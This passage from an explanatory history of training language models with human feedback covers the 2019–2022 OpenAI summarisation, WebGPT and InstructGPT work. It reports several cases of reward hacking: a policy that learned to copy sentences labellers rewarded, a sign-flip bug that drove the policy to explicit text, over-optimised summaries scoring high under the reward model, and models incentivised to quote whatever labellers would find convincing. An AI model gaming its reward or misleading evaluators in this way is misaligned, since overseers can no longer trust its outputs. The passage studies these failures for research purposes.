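The supervised model had higher ROUGE scores than the feedback model in both collections, but labellers preferred the feedback model by a wide margin. Paulus and colleagues had found a similar mismatch between ROUGE and human judgement, which exposed a fault in ROUGE. That conclusion was harder to draw here, because the same labellers also preferred the feedback model to nearly all the human-written summaries. They also narrowly preferred the first three sentences of the source, a baseline that requires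 no learning, to the feedback model.

The effect of more labels was unclear. On Reddit posts, the model trained on 60,000 labels won 79 per cent of comparisons with a model trained on 15,000, but only 40 per cent with one trained on 30,000. On news, it won 47 per cent against the 15,000-label model and 62 per cent against the 30,000-label model. The researchers reported significant benefits from more data, up to 60,000 labels, but said the human evaluations showed this less clearly. Their ROUGE scores support the claimed benefit on Reddit, but on news the model with the fewest labels scored highest. Results varied considerably between runs, and repeating runs with human labels was expensive.

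Online collection appeared to help, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. On Reddit, labellers preferred the online model to the offline one 71 per cent of the time according to the paper's introduction, but 64 per cent according to its table of results. On news, the figure is 65 per cent. Online collection also raised the average ROUGE score on news from 25.6 to 28.7, though according to a footnote this gain might be largely noise. Average ROUGE scores on Reddit were almost the same. The researchers read the offline model's Reddit summaries and often found them inaccurate.

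### Whole sentences from the source

Unlike some earlier summarisers, the feedback model had no special mechanism for copying, but it learned to copy anyway. The table below includes the share of sentences copied whole, calculated from figures in OpenAI's announcement. The researchers judged accuracy themselves on 30 summaries per collection, counting a summary as accurate if the source supported everything in it.

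| Summaries | Copied, Reddit | Accurate, Reddit | Copied, news | Accurate, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned GPT-2 | 4% | 6 of 30 | 8% | 6 of 30 |
| Feedback model | 71% | 26 of 30 | 98% | 29 of 30 |
| Supervised model | 3% | 8 of 30 | 16% | 19 of 30 |
| Combined model | 6% | 11 of 30 | 30% | 20 of 30 |
| Human references | 1% | – | 3% | – |

The paper's main text gives the feedback model's accuracy as 90 and 95 per cent, but the counts give 87 and 97 per cent. Thirty summaries are too few for a precise estimate, but the difference between 26 and 8 is very unlikely to be due to chance.

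The supervised and combined models reworded the source but often misstated it by swapping names or merging sentences that did not belong together. In one Reddit post, a musician writes that Emma Blackery's songs move them for reasons they cannot explain, and later that they are jealous of her ability. The supervised model's summary was "I'm jealous of Emma Blackery's music and I have no clue why."

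Ziegler and colleagues called the feedback models "smart copiers" because they chose what to copy. On news, the feedback model began its summary with the article's first three words 78 per cent of the time, but it did so only 1.4 per cent of the time when the article opened with a label such as "Winner:". On Reddit, the rate fell from 28 per cent to 0.2 per cent when a post began with a word such as "hi" or "okay". But the untuned model also avoided such openings, and its rate on news fell from 10.4 to 1.0 per cent. The researchers therefore could not show that the reward model had learned anything more sophisticated than rewarding copying.

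When Hugging Face reproduced the code in 2023, it tried one summarisation run. The reward rose, but the model appeared to overfit, and its output did not resemble the smart copying of 2019. The run took almost four days and cost nearly $3,000, so the company did not pursue a full reproduction. Some of OpenAI's original data was also missing or corrupted. The attempt suggests that the 2019 result may depend on details of the training, though one run does not refute it.

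### Why copying won

Ziegler and colleagues offered two explanations for the copying. The first is that copying is the easiest way to be accurate. They had told labellers to reject summaries with information not in the source, but had not told them to penalise copying. Untuned GPT-2 sometimes copied a sentence, and the result was accurate. Labellers chose those summaries, the reward model learned to score them highly, and the policy copied more.

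A small reward advantage for copied sentences could have been enough to cause the copying. On Reddit, training raised the share of copied sentences from 4 to 71 per cent, which multiplies the odds of copying by about 64. If each sentence is treated as a separate choice, the formula for the best policy under the penalty, with β at 0.03, implies that a copied sentence needs a reward lead of only 0.03 × ln 64, or about 0.12, to produce this increase. That is an eighth of the standard deviation of rewards for the untuned model's summaries.

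But a few copied sentences at the start cannot be the whole explanation. On Reddit, the supervised model started out copying almost as often, 3 per cent of the time. The same multiplication of the odds would have raised that to about 67 per cent, but after training on human choices it copied only 6 per cent of its sentences. The accuracy of the models' own wording does not explain the difference either, since the supervised model was accurate on 8 of 30 posts and untuned GPT-2 on 6.

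The other explanation is that labellers used copying as a shortcut. Checking whether a sentence appears in the source is much quicker than checking whether a reworded sentence is true. OpenAI suggested in its announcement that labellers wanted to work quickly and could do so with the rule "if the summary copies, then select it." The main evidence is that labellers preferred the first three sentences of the source to the human-written references 97 per cent of the time on Reddit and 89 per cent on news. The researchers disagreed, because they found the references accurate and better at conveying the overall message.

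The feedback model's wins over the supervised model are consistent with both explanations. The supervised summaries were often wrong, so careful and hurried labellers would both have rejected many of them. The comparison with the reference summaries is more informative, but only if those summaries were good.

On news articles, careful labellers may often have had good reasons to prefer copied sentences. Stiennon and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the 2019 experiments, trained and monitored their labellers much more closely, and they too preferred an article's first three sentences to the reference summary. On a scale from 1 to 7, they gave the opening sentences 6.23 and the references 5.54. The opening sentences were about 50 per cent longer, and adjusting for length reduced their score to 5.68, which was still slightly higher. The researchers examined 20 cases in which the reference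 had lost by at least three points. In 13 of them the reference omitted a key point, and in 10 it contained information that was not in the article. The references were highlights from the news sites, which editors often wrote for people who had already seen the headline. The 2019 instructions also told labellers to reject added information, which gave them another reason to prefer copied sentences.

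*Leveraging Lead Bias for Zero-shot Abstractive News Summarization* (2019) describes a human evaluation on two other news collections, DUC2003 and XSum, in which labellers gave the human references the highest scores for both readability and relevance, above the opening sentences. So readers do not always prefer copied openings, despite the weakness in one collection's references.

The Reddit results are harder to justify. Stiennon and colleagues later found that simple copying methods did poorly on Reddit posts with their trained labellers, which suggests that the 2019 labellers' overwhelming preference for opening sentences came partly from the way they worked. However, the later team had removed very short, very long and otherwise unsuitable reference summaries. The 2019 references included jokes such as "Emma music gud yes very love magic", the musician's own summary of the post about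 Emma Blackery, which tells a reader less than almost any sentence from the post would.

A more direct test would have paired copied and reworded summaries that covered the same points and were equally accurate. A preference for the copied ones would have suggested that labellers were using the shortcut, because careful labellers would have had little reason to favour them.

### How often people agreed

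Ziegler and colleagues later checked the quality of the labels for two of the four tasks. For each, they took 100 requests that five labellers had answered, and two authors labelled each request. The table shows how often two people picked the same best candidate out of four.

| Pair | Positive sentiment | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Two random picks | 25% | 25% |
| Two labellers | 38% (±2) | 46% (±2) |
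| An author and a labeller | 44% (±5) | 38% (±5) |
| Two authors | 62% (±5) | 61% (±5) |

The paper's main text also gives the figures 38 and 46 per cent, but describes them as agreement between the authors and the labellers. The table lists them as agreement between pairs of labellers.

Labellers agreed more often than chance but much less often than the authors did, partly because the task was difficult. People might have to decide whether a summary that left out a main point was worse than one that contained a small error, and many of the candidate summaries were similar.

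If labellers shared the authors' standard but made random mistakes, two labellers would usually agree less often than a labeller and an author, because both labellers could be wrong. The sentiment figures in the table fit this pattern, with two labellers agreeing 38 per cent of the time and a labeller and an author 44 per cent. For the Reddit summaries, the corresponding figures were 46 and 38 per cent, which suggests that labellers shared a standard for summaries that the authors did not. This is weak evidence, because the difference is small relative to the margins of error. It also can't show that the shared standard was copying, because all of these summaries came from untuned GPT-2, which rarely copied.

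### Testing with the labellers who trained the model

The feedback model learned from the choices of Scale AI's labellers, and the same group then judged its summaries. Ziegler and colleagues called this practice "perilous". A win shows that the reward model learned what the labellers chose and that the policy learned to produce it, but not that the labellers chose well. If they had favoured summaries for a bad reason, such as copied text, the feedback model would have learned to produce such summaries and won because of it. The supervised model had no such advantage because it had learned from the reference summaries.

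The same caution applies less strongly to the style tasks. Labellers could judge a 24-token continuation without checking it against a long source, and readers can see from the printed samples that the text became happier or more descriptive.

The researchers could get a partly independent check by judging the results themselves. They did so routinely during the project, because they knew they would attempt the task honestly, but they were uneasy about publishing verdicts on their own models. The only such judgments they published were the accuracy counts. They also printed samples so that readers could judge for themselves.

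### The reversed reward

One training run went wrong in a way that showed how well the method could pursue a bad goal. While reorganising the code, the team introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. On its own, this would usually have produced gibberish, because a reversed penalty encourages the policy to move away from natural text. But the same bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, and the two reversals cancelled out for that term. In effect, the policy was trying to maximise

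$$-r(x,y) - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}$$

Training therefore pushed the policy towards fluent text that the labellers would like least. Labellers on the sentiment task had instructions to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative, even if its tone was happy. The policy soon produced only explicit text, no matter how innocent the opening passage was.

The researchers were asleep while this happened and discovered it only after training had finished. The KL penalty kept the text natural, as intended, but it did not check whether the reward favoured the right outputs. The team suggested a control like the cord in Toyota's factories, which any worker can pull to stop the production line. It would have let any labeller who saw the explicit text halt the training.

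### Batches and clearer questions

Ziegler and colleagues concluded that data quality was the main limit on their results and that online collection had made it worse. Hurried checks had failed to catch labellers rewarding copying, which was one reason they planned to switch to batches. They had some evidence that batches would not reduce performance, since Jiwei Li and colleagues had found in 2016 that online and batched training worked about equally well in simulated dialogue. Batches would also give researchers time to choose which responses to label, such as those for which the reward model's predictions were least certain. The 2020 work on summarisation collected labels in batches, as planned.

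Averaging more labels would reduce random errors, but it would not make the question clearer. The team therefore proposed asking people to describe what was wrong with a summary or suggest a correction, an approach that later work on written criticism and rubrics developed. Suppose a summary gives the wrong name and omits the outcome of the story. Two people may disagree about which fault is worse, and so may choose differently between this summary and another. But if one reports the wrong name and the other reports the omission, each can check the other's answer and agree that the fault is real. That would make it easier to tell a careless labeller from one who weighed the faults differently.

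## Summarisation with better labels and larger models, 2020

Ziegler and colleagues blamed hurried labelling for much of what went wrong with their summaries. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the work with careful labellers. They trained models on people's comparisons of Reddit summaries, and labellers preferred the models' summaries to the human-written ones. This time the labellers' judgements also matched the researchers' own. But the team changed the size of the models, their starting point and part of the algorithm as well, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the labels.

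### What changed after 2019

| | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 774 million | 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion |
| Main model's starting point | GPT-2 without fine-tuning | A model fine-tuned on human-written summaries |
| Collection of labels | Online | Large batches |
| Each question | Best of four | Better of two |
| Comparisons | 60,000 | 64,832 |
| Prediction of reward in PPO | Extra layer on the policy | Separate network |

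The new models used the same design as GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2. The team filtered about three million Reddit posts down to 123,169, keeping only those from forums that a general reader could follow and with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens. They defined a good summary as one of at most 48 tokens that faithfully conveys the post to someone who cannot read it.

OpenAI used about 80 contractors as labellers, according to its announcement of the work, *learning to summarize with human feedback*. It paid them by the hour rather than by the summary, so they had less reason to favour copied sentences for being quick to check. Researchers trained the contractors, answered their questions in a shared chat room, held individual video calls with them, and compared the contractors' choices with their own throughout the project.

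Before seeing the post, labellers read each summary and wrote down what they took it to mean. This step revealed missing facts that someone who already knows the story can fill in without noticing. Labellers then read the post and recorded on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one summary was better than the other.

The team collected labels in batches, as planned in 2019, and trained each reward model on all the comparisons so far. New batches mixed summaries from the latest policy with those from other sources. The reward model used the two-way Bradley–Terry loss, and the researchers shifted its scores so that the human-written summaries averaged zero. With this loss, a summary that scores 1 has a predicted 73 per cent chance of beating a human-written summary of the same post that scores 0.

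In the 2019 PPO setup, the layer that predicted rewards was part of the policy, so training it also changed the layers that generated the text. Stiennon and colleagues were concerned that this could damage the pretrained policy early in training, so they used a separate network to predict rewards, starting it as a copy of the reward model. In a direct comparison, the separate network led to clearly higher rewards than the shared one but used more memory.

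### Whether the labels improved

On pairs of summaries from the 1.3-billion-parameter supervised model, labellers agreed with researchers 77 per cent of the time (±2), and researchers agreed with each other 73 per cent of the time (±4). The margins overlap, so the labellers matched researchers' judgements about as well as other researchers did.

The corresponding figures for 2019 look much lower, but labellers then chose among four summaries, so random picks would have agreed 25 per cent of the time instead of 50. A rough correction is to divide the agreement above chance by its maximum possible value, which gives (a − c)/(1 − c), where a is the rate of agreement and c is the rate expected by chance.

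| Reddit summaries | Labeller and researcher | Two researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 2019, best of four | 46%, or 0.28 corrected | 61%, or 0.48 corrected |
| 2020, better of two | 77%, or 0.54 corrected | 73%, or 0.46 corrected |

The researchers agreed with each other about as well in both years, which suggests that the task had not become much easier. Agreement between researchers and labellers rose from well below that level to about the same level. Ziegler and colleagues give the 2019 figure as 46 per cent in their main text but as 38 per cent, or 0.17 corrected, in a table. The table's figures would make the rise larger. The comparison is inexact, partly because the 2020 figures leave out pairs on which either person had no preference. But the rise is probably too large for such details to explain, and it is the best evidence that the labels were better.

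The labels were still noisy. Labellers agreed with each other 72 per cent of the time across the training data. Using the majority label from three labellers raised agreement with the researchers from 72 to 77 per cent, but the team usually bought one label per pair because labelling more pairs seemed a better use of the money. Researchers agreed with each other about 65 per cent of the time on the hardest pairs, which were two varied samples from the same trained policy, and about 95 per cent of the time when they had discussed the pair first. Discussion may have raised agreement because one researcher had often missed something that the other pointed out, or because they tended to defer to each other.

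Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested how agreement between labellers affects a comparison's usefulness for training. They picked out the released comparisons that several people had judged. In one pair, all 22 people chose the same summary, while another pair split them 11 to 11. They trained reward models on sets of 2,000 comparisons and tested them on 1,267 others. The model trained on the pairs with the least agreement was clearly the worst. The most accurate model was trained on a mix of easy and hard pairs, and it did better than the one trained only on the pairs with the most agreement. People agree most readily when one summary is plainly bad, and a reward model learns little from such pairs about choosing between two decent summaries.

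### Results on Reddit posts

Labellers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter feedback model's summaries to the human-written ones 61 per cent of the time. The figure was 43 per cent for a supervised model about ten times as large, with 12 billion parameters, and about 70 per cent for the 6.7-billion-parameter feedback model.

Some of that margin came from length. Labellers tended to prefer longer summaries, and the feedback models learned to write up to the limit. To estimate how much this mattered, the researchers fitted a logistic regression to the labellers' choices. If P is the probability that a summary by model i beats one by model j, and ℓ is length, the regression has the form

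$$\ln \frac{P}{1-P} = a_i - a_j + b \ln \frac{\ell_i}{\ell_j}$$

The a values measure each model's quality apart from length, and b measures the effect of length. Setting the two lengths equal removes the last term and gives the expected preference between summaries of the same length. This lowered the preference for the larger feedback model's summaries from 70 to about 65 per cent. On the regression's logarithmic scale, these figures are 0.85 and 0.62, so length accounted for a little over a quarter of the lead. The method assumes that extra length helps every model's summaries equally, which may not be true.

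Labellers also scored summaries from 1 to 7 for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. The feedback models beat the supervised ones on all four, most clearly on coverage. Labellers gave a perfect overall score to 45 per cent of the larger feedback model's summaries, compared with 23 per cent of the human-written summaries and 20 per cent of those from the supervised model of the same size. They still found inaccurate statements in the feedback model's summaries. OpenAI concluded that the models had probably not reached human level, because Reddit users' summaries of their own posts are not the best that people can write.

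In *on learning to summarize*, a commentary posted soon after the paper, the blogger nostalgebraist objected that the same pool of labellers seemed to have supplied the training comparisons and judged the final models. Ziegler and colleagues had raised the same problem about their own work. The researchers' checks answer part of the objection. Labellers agreed with the researchers 73 per cent of the time (±3) in the final evaluation too, so the models had not merely learned a labeller's shortcut. But labellers and researchers were both applying the researchers' definition of a good summary, and a reader who wanted something shorter might have chosen differently.

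### Transfer to news articles

The team then gave the models news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, which were more than twice as long as the Reddit posts and quite different in style. The models had seen news during pretraining, but the comparisons and reinforcement learning had used only Reddit posts.

Labellers rated the larger feedback model's summaries almost as highly as those of a model of the same size fine-tuned on the news summaries themselves, although the feedback model used about half as many tokens. The difference in length ruled out simple pairwise comparison, so the researchers used the 7-point scale and adjusted the ratings for length. After adjustment, the feedback model scored higher than the human-written references. Supervised models trained only on Reddit did markedly worse on news than the feedback models.

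The reward model had therefore learned something about summaries in general. But the news references were a weak standard of comparison because they left out information and added unsupported material. Matching the fine-tuned model is more impressive, although that model had learned to imitate the same references.

### What the reward model learned

The team trained reward models of seven sizes, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons. Doubling the number of comparisons raised accuracy on new pairs by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8. At these rates, eight times as many comparisons should add about 3.3 points, and going from the smallest model to the largest, which was about 80 times the size (6.3 doublings), should add about 11. Trained on all the data, the 6.7-billion-parameter model was nearly as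 accurate as a single human labeller.

The researchers also tested whether the reward models responded to meaning. They took human-written summaries and reversed the roles of the people in them, so that a sentence such as "My sister lied to me" became "I lied to my sister". This changes the story but hardly affects word overlap. The smaller reward model preferred the original 92.9 per cent of the time and the larger one 97.2 per cent. In another test, labellers made small edits to improve summaries. The larger reward model preferred the improved version 82.8 per cent of the time, and a separate group of people did so 84.1 per cent.

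The larger reward model's weak point was length. When an edit improved a summary but made it shorter, people preferred the edited version 76.4 per cent of the time, while the larger reward model preferred it only 62.6 per cent of the time. (A table in the paper's appendix gives slightly different figures, 76.2 and 66.0.) The reward model had learned an exaggerated version of the labellers' preference for longer summaries. A policy trained on that reward would get more reward for adding words than the labellers' choices justified.

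The larger reward model agreed with labellers about news summaries 66.5 per cent of the time, almost as often as labellers agreed with each other (66.9 per cent). The reward models' training had included no labelled news summaries.

### Which change mattered

One reader of *on learning to summarize* guessed that better labels and larger models explained most of the improvement since 2019. The KL penalty could not explain it, because the earlier system had one too. Another reader had tried the 2019 method on music, using his own ratings, with little success. He doubted that poor labels were the problem, since he was the best judge of his own taste. He suspected that larger models learn more from the same number of labels.

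The trend in reward-model accuracy gives a rough sense of how much size could contribute. Going from 774 million parameters to 1.3 billion, about three-quarters of a doubling, adds some 1.3 points of accuracy. Going from 774 million to 6.7 billion adds between five and six. Size may therefore account for much of the larger model's lead over the smaller one, but it does not explain the smaller model's success well, because that model was less than twice the size of the 2019 GPT-2 model. The estimate covers only the reward model's judgement, and the GPT-3 design may have improved the writing in other ways.

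Wholesale copying probably disappeared because training started from a supervised model. The combined model of 2019 also started from one, and it rarely copied even with the old labels. But most of its Reddit summaries were inaccurate, so a supervised start was not enough to produce good summaries.

In 2024 Hugging Face published an open reproduction of the Reddit work with a different family of models, Pythia. Summary quality again rose with model size, and the 2.8- and 6.9-billion-parameter models outperformed the 1.3-billion-parameter model that OpenAI had released. This confirms that size helps once the labels are good. Nobody has published a test that trains the 2020 models on the 2019 labels, so the main evidence for the better labels is their increased agreement with researchers. That is strong evidence that the labels improved, but only indirect evidence of how much they improved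 the summaries.

### Optimising the reward too far

Stiennon and colleagues tested how far training against a frozen reward model could go. They trained a series of policies on an earlier version of their reward model, each with a different KL penalty. A weaker penalty allowed stronger optimisation. Labellers then compared each policy's summaries with the human-written ones, and the researchers compared the results with the preferences the reward model predicted.

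With light optimisation, predicted and actual preferences both rose. With more optimisation, the predicted preference kept rising while people's actual preference levelled off and then fell, so that higher learned rewards eventually went with summaries people liked less. Training past the point where a higher learned reward still means better quality to people is called over-optimisation.

The most extreme policy had a KL divergence of about 250 from the supervised model. For a 48-token summary, that is about 5.2 per token, which means the policy gave each token it wrote, on average, about 180 times the probability that the supervised model did. In one post, an athletic 28-year-old asked whether it was too late to take up gymnastics. A lightly optimised model's summary restated the question in one plain sentence. The over-optimised summary began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing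 gymnastics hobby" and ended with a rude plea to change a "policy" that the post never mentioned. Many other summaries ended with nearly the same plea, whatever the post was about. The summaries still conveyed the rough gist of each post, and they were long, which fits the reward model's known bias towards length.

OpenAI reported that the summaries people liked best had about the same predicted reward as the 99th percentile of the human-written ones. The reward model may become unreliable beyond that point because so few human-written summaries scored higher. Christiano and colleagues had concluded in 2017 that people must give feedback throughout training. The 2020 result suggests a less strict rule for language models, that a frozen reward model can work well if the penalty keeps the policy close to labelled text, and that new batches of labels can extend the range where the model is reliable.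 Later researchers fitted mathematical laws to curves showing how quality changes as a policy is optimised against a reward model.

### ROUGE as a target

The same decline might have occurred with any imperfect score, so the team compared the learned reward and ROUGE as optimisation targets. They used best-of-n sampling, which involves no training. The supervised model writes n summaries of a post, and a program keeps the highest-scoring one. A larger n means stronger optimisation.

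The KL divergence of this procedure has an exact formula, provided that there are no ties. Let u be the share of the model's summaries that score below a given one. The best of n has rank u only if the other n − 1 all fall below it, which makes that rank $n u^{n-1}$ times as likely as in ordinary sampling. Averaging the logarithm of this ratio over the selected summaries gives

$$\mathrm{KL} = \int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \ln\!\left(n u^{n-1}\right) du = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

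The divergence is 1.8 for n = 16 and only 5.9 for n = 1,000. Best-of-n therefore stays at the low end of the range, far below the worst policy's 250.

Even there, selecting by ROUGE improved the summaries less than selecting by any of the learned rewards. Labellers' preference peaked at a smaller n and at a substantially lower level. The result is stronger than it first appears because ROUGE had an advantage. It compares each candidate with the human-written summary of the same post, while the reward model scores the candidate using only the post.

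ROUGE also became less useful as the models improved. When labellers compared two summaries by supervised models, they preferred the one with the higher ROUGE score about 57 per cent of the time. For two summaries by a feedback model, this fell to about 50 per cent, no better than chance, while the reward model still agreed with labellers 62 per cent of the time. Two good summaries of a post may differ in judgement and emphasis but share just as many words with the summary its author wrote.

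### The cost and the missing comparison

Reinforcement learning for the 6.7-billion-parameter model took about 320 GPU-days, equivalent to running 64 graphics processors for five days. Labelling took thousands of hours. Each thousand hours works out to about 55 seconds for each of the 64,832 comparisons, so several thousand would mean several minutes per comparison. The researchers also spent much of their own time on training and checks. OpenAI argued that the method was still cheaper than building a larger model, because a small model trained on feedback had beaten a much larger supervised one.

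The feedback models' victory is less conclusive than it looks, because the supervised models learned only from summaries that Reddit users had written for free, while the feedback models also learned from thousands of hours of careful, paid judgement. A fair test would have been to pay the same labellers to write good summaries for the same number of hours, then fine-tune a model on those. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledged this and said they could not afford to run such a test. They expected learning from comparisons to have the advantage mainly on tasks where good demonstrations take much skill or time, and a 48-token summary takes little of either.

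Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter ran a partial version of the test in *Balancing the Budget* (2025). They fixed the total number of training examples, at between 100 and 20,000, and varied the split between demonstrations and comparisons. For summarisation, the demonstrations were ordinary Reddit summaries and the comparisons came from the 2020 collection. They used Direct Preference Optimization, which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model.

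Demonstrations alone worked best with fewer than 1,000 examples, but with more, the best mixtures were mostly comparisons. On summarisation, training on 5,000 examples, a quarter of them demonstrations, worked about as well as training on 20,000, three-quarters of them demonstrations. These results are for models of seven and eight billion parameters, and they support spending most of a large budget on comparisons if the two kinds of example cost about the same. Raghavendra and colleagues cite estimates for human work of $0.50 to $1.00 per demonstration and $0.67 per comparison.

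But the demonstrations were again the free summaries that labellers had already found lacking, and GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, did the judging instead of people. The experiment shows that comparisons add more than further mediocre demonstrations do, but it did not test a model trained on 60,000 summaries written by the contractors who labelled the comparisons.

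## From single tasks to open-ended requests, 2021 onwards

A labeller can read a Reddit post in a minute or two and then judge a summary of it. In 2021 and 2022 OpenAI extended the method to summaries of whole novels, answers that require research, and the varied requests its customers sent. Judging a novel's summary or a researched answer takes much more work, so the researchers first had to make judging easier for those tasks.

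### Judging a book in pieces

To compare two summaries of a novel, a labeller would have to read the novel. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) estimated in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* that this would make each label more than 50 times as expensive as their method, which splits the task. A program cuts the book into passages, and a model from the GPT-3 family summarises each one. The program then joins neighbouring summaries for the same model to summarise, and the process repeats until one summary remains. Each step shortens the text by a factor of five to ten. At a factor of ten, a 100,000-word novel shrinks to 10,000 words, then 1,000, then 100. The model also receives the preceding summaries from the same level, which cover the story so far.

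Labellers worked on single steps, writing example summaries and comparing pairs of the model's summaries. They judged each summary only against the text the model had received for that step. Training then followed the 2020 method. Because the 2020 models had learned to write as much as the length limit allowed, the new instructions told labellers to judge how good a summary was for its length.

For the final test, the researchers took the 40 most popular books of 2020, which were too recent for GPT-3 to have seen. Two labellers read each book, wrote a summary of it, and rated the models' summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. The best model, with 175 billion parameters, scored 6 on just over 5 per cent of its summaries and 5 on just over 15 per cent. Human-written summaries sometimes got those scores too, but were much better on average. Reinforcement learning clearly beat imitation alone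 at this size, but the improvement was smaller with six billion parameters.

Many of the model's summaries read like lists of events. Some errors came from splitting the book into passages. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants a dance, but the model saw only the passage and reported a marriage proposal. A labeller who saw only the passage could have made the same mistake. Splitting also works badly for a clue that becomes important 200 pages later, or for a resentment that builds through details too small to be included in any one summary. Errors at the lower levels accumulate, and whole-book summaries got lower ratings than any of the individual steps.

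Wu and colleagues also ran a version of the test that Stiennon and colleagues could not afford, in which the same trained labellers supply both the demonstrations and the comparisons. They used single passages and the six-billion-parameter model. Training on about 5,000 demonstrations and 5,000 comparisons worked about as well as imitating 10,000 demonstrations. Training on 10,000 of each worked significantly better than imitating 20,000 demonstrations. A comparison took a third as long to collect as a demonstration, so the better model needed only two-thirds of the labelling time. This is stronger evidence for comparisons than the 2020 results, which relied on free summaries of uneven quality as demonstrations. The results also suggest that demonstrations are a better use of the labelling budget until the model is reasonably good.

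### Answers that carry their sources

Labellers may need hours of reading to check an answer to a research question, such as why people consider some words rude. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) gave GPT-3 a text-only web browser with a small set of commands, such as searching, following a link, scrolling and quoting a passage. When it stopped browsing, the model wrote an answer from the question and the passages it had quoted. Labellers could then check whether the quotations supported the answer, which is easier than establishing the truth from scratch and gives labellers a clearer procedure to agree on.

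GPT-3 could not use the browser's commands at first, so people demonstrated them by using the browser to answer about 6,000 questions. Most of the questions came from a Reddit forum where users ask for simple explanations. Labellers then compared about 21,500 pairs of answers. About 16,000 of these comparisons were used to train the final reward models, and the rest were used for testing.

In the best system, a 175-billion-parameter model trained to imitate the demonstrations wrote 64 answers to each question, and the reward model picked one. The system used no reinforcement learning. Labellers preferred its answers to the demonstrators' own 56 per cent of the time. Imitation alone would not normally take a model past 50 per cent, though Nakano and colleagues note that it could if the model were more consistent than the people it copied. The system's answers beat the most popular Reddit answers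 69 per cent of the time. For the Reddit comparison, the researchers removed the model's citations, because Reddit answers rarely have any, and hired new contractors who had not seen the detailed instructions. They trusted the comparison with the demonstrators more, because many Reddit answers were low-effort and recognisably different in style from the model's.

Labellers preferred best-of-64 answers to those of the imitation model 68 per cent of the time. For answers from a PPO-trained model, the figure was 58 per cent. Combining the two methods added little to best-of-64 alone. Selection let the system visit many more pages and choose an answer after seeing what each attempt had found. It also kept answers close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on. The formula for best-of-n gives a KL divergence of ln 64 − 63/64, or about 3.2, from the model being sampled, and most of the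 labelled answers came from imitation models and best-of-n selection. However, best-of-64 requires enough computing to generate 64 answers for every question.

Sources help a judge only if they are representative of the evidence. The researchers warned that their training gave the model an incentive to quote whatever labellers would find convincing, which is one way a learned reward can mislead.

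### InstructGPT and its customers' requests

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI applied the method to a wide range of requests. Most of their prompts came from customers trying out earlier models on the company's website. Nearly half asked for writing, such as a story or an advertisement. Others asked for ideas, answers, conversation or rewording, and only 4 per cent asked for summaries. GPT-3 often handled such prompts badly because it had learned to continue web pages. For example, when it was instructed in French to write a story about a time-travelling frog, it wrote more instructions for stories instead.

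About 40 contractors, chosen with a screening test, supplied the labels. They wrote example answers for supervised fine-tuning, which used about 13,000 prompts. For each of another 33,000 prompts, they ranked four to nine outputs. PPO then trained the policy on 31,000 prompts without human labels.

Rankings save reading time, since a ranking of K outputs contains K(K − 1)/2 comparisons. Four outputs yield six and nine yield 36. But these comparisons overlap. With nine outputs, each one appears in eight comparisons, and when the researchers shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. They solved this by processing every pair from a prompt at once and averaging the loss. With σ(z) for 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), the function in the Bradley–Terry formula, the loss is

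$$\text{loss}(r) = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\ln \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)\big]$$

where y⁺ is the higher-ranked output of a pair and y⁻ the lower. The division keeps a prompt with 36 pairs from counting six times as much as a prompt with six. A single reward model with six billion parameters served for policies of every size, because training one with 175 billion was unstable and costly.

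Labellers preferred the outputs of the smallest InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of GPT-3, with 175 billion. With 175 billion parameters each, InstructGPT was preferred 85 per cent of the time (±3). On tasks such as summarisation, where an answer should contain only information from the prompt, 21 per cent of InstructGPT's answers contained made-up information, compared with 41 per cent of GPT-3's. Reinforcement learning for the largest model took about 1.6 per cent of the compute used to pretrain GPT-3.

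Ziegler and colleagues had called it perilous to test a model on the people who trained it. Ouyang and colleagues addressed this danger by recruiting a separate group of labellers who had supplied no training data, and this group preferred InstructGPT about as strongly as the original labellers did. They also divided the original labellers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models were 72.4 per cent accurate at predicting the choices of the labellers they had learned from and 69.6 per cent accurate for the remaining group. The preferences were evidently shared across this workforce, but it was mostly young, English-speaking, and from the United States or South-East Asia, so these results are weak evidence of how far people in general share them.

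The test prompts favoured InstructGPT, since customers had written them for earlier versions of it. On prompts written for GPT-3 the results were similar.

### Losses on standard benchmarks

Training on customers' requests made the models worse at some tasks GPT-3 had done well. The table shows results for the 175-billion-parameter models when the prompt included a few worked examples. SQuAD and DROP test reading comprehension, and their F-scores measure the overlap in words between an answer and the correct one. HellaSwag tests whether a model can choose the most sensible continuation of a passage. The translation scores are BLEU.

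| Benchmark | GPT-3 | Supervised model | PPO | PPO with pretraining mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD v2 | 69.75 | 65.90 | 51.95 | 69.93 |
| DROP | 35.27 | 35.85 | 27.78 | 33.34 |
| HellaSwag | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| French to English | 39.93 | 35.07 | 26.58 | 36.76 |

OpenAI called this an alignment tax, a loss of performance that comes from making a model do what users want. Some of the loss may be due to style. If the correct answer is "25 to 44" and the model writes "People aged 25 to 44 were the second largest group", the response contains all three words of the correct answer but is ten words long, so its F-score is 6/13, or 0.46. Style cannot explain the drop on HellaSwag, where the model only has to give the right option the highest probability.

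The remedy resembles the mixed loss that Paulus and colleagues had used in 2017. During reinforcement learning, the researchers kept training the policy to predict text from GPT-3's original training data, and maximised

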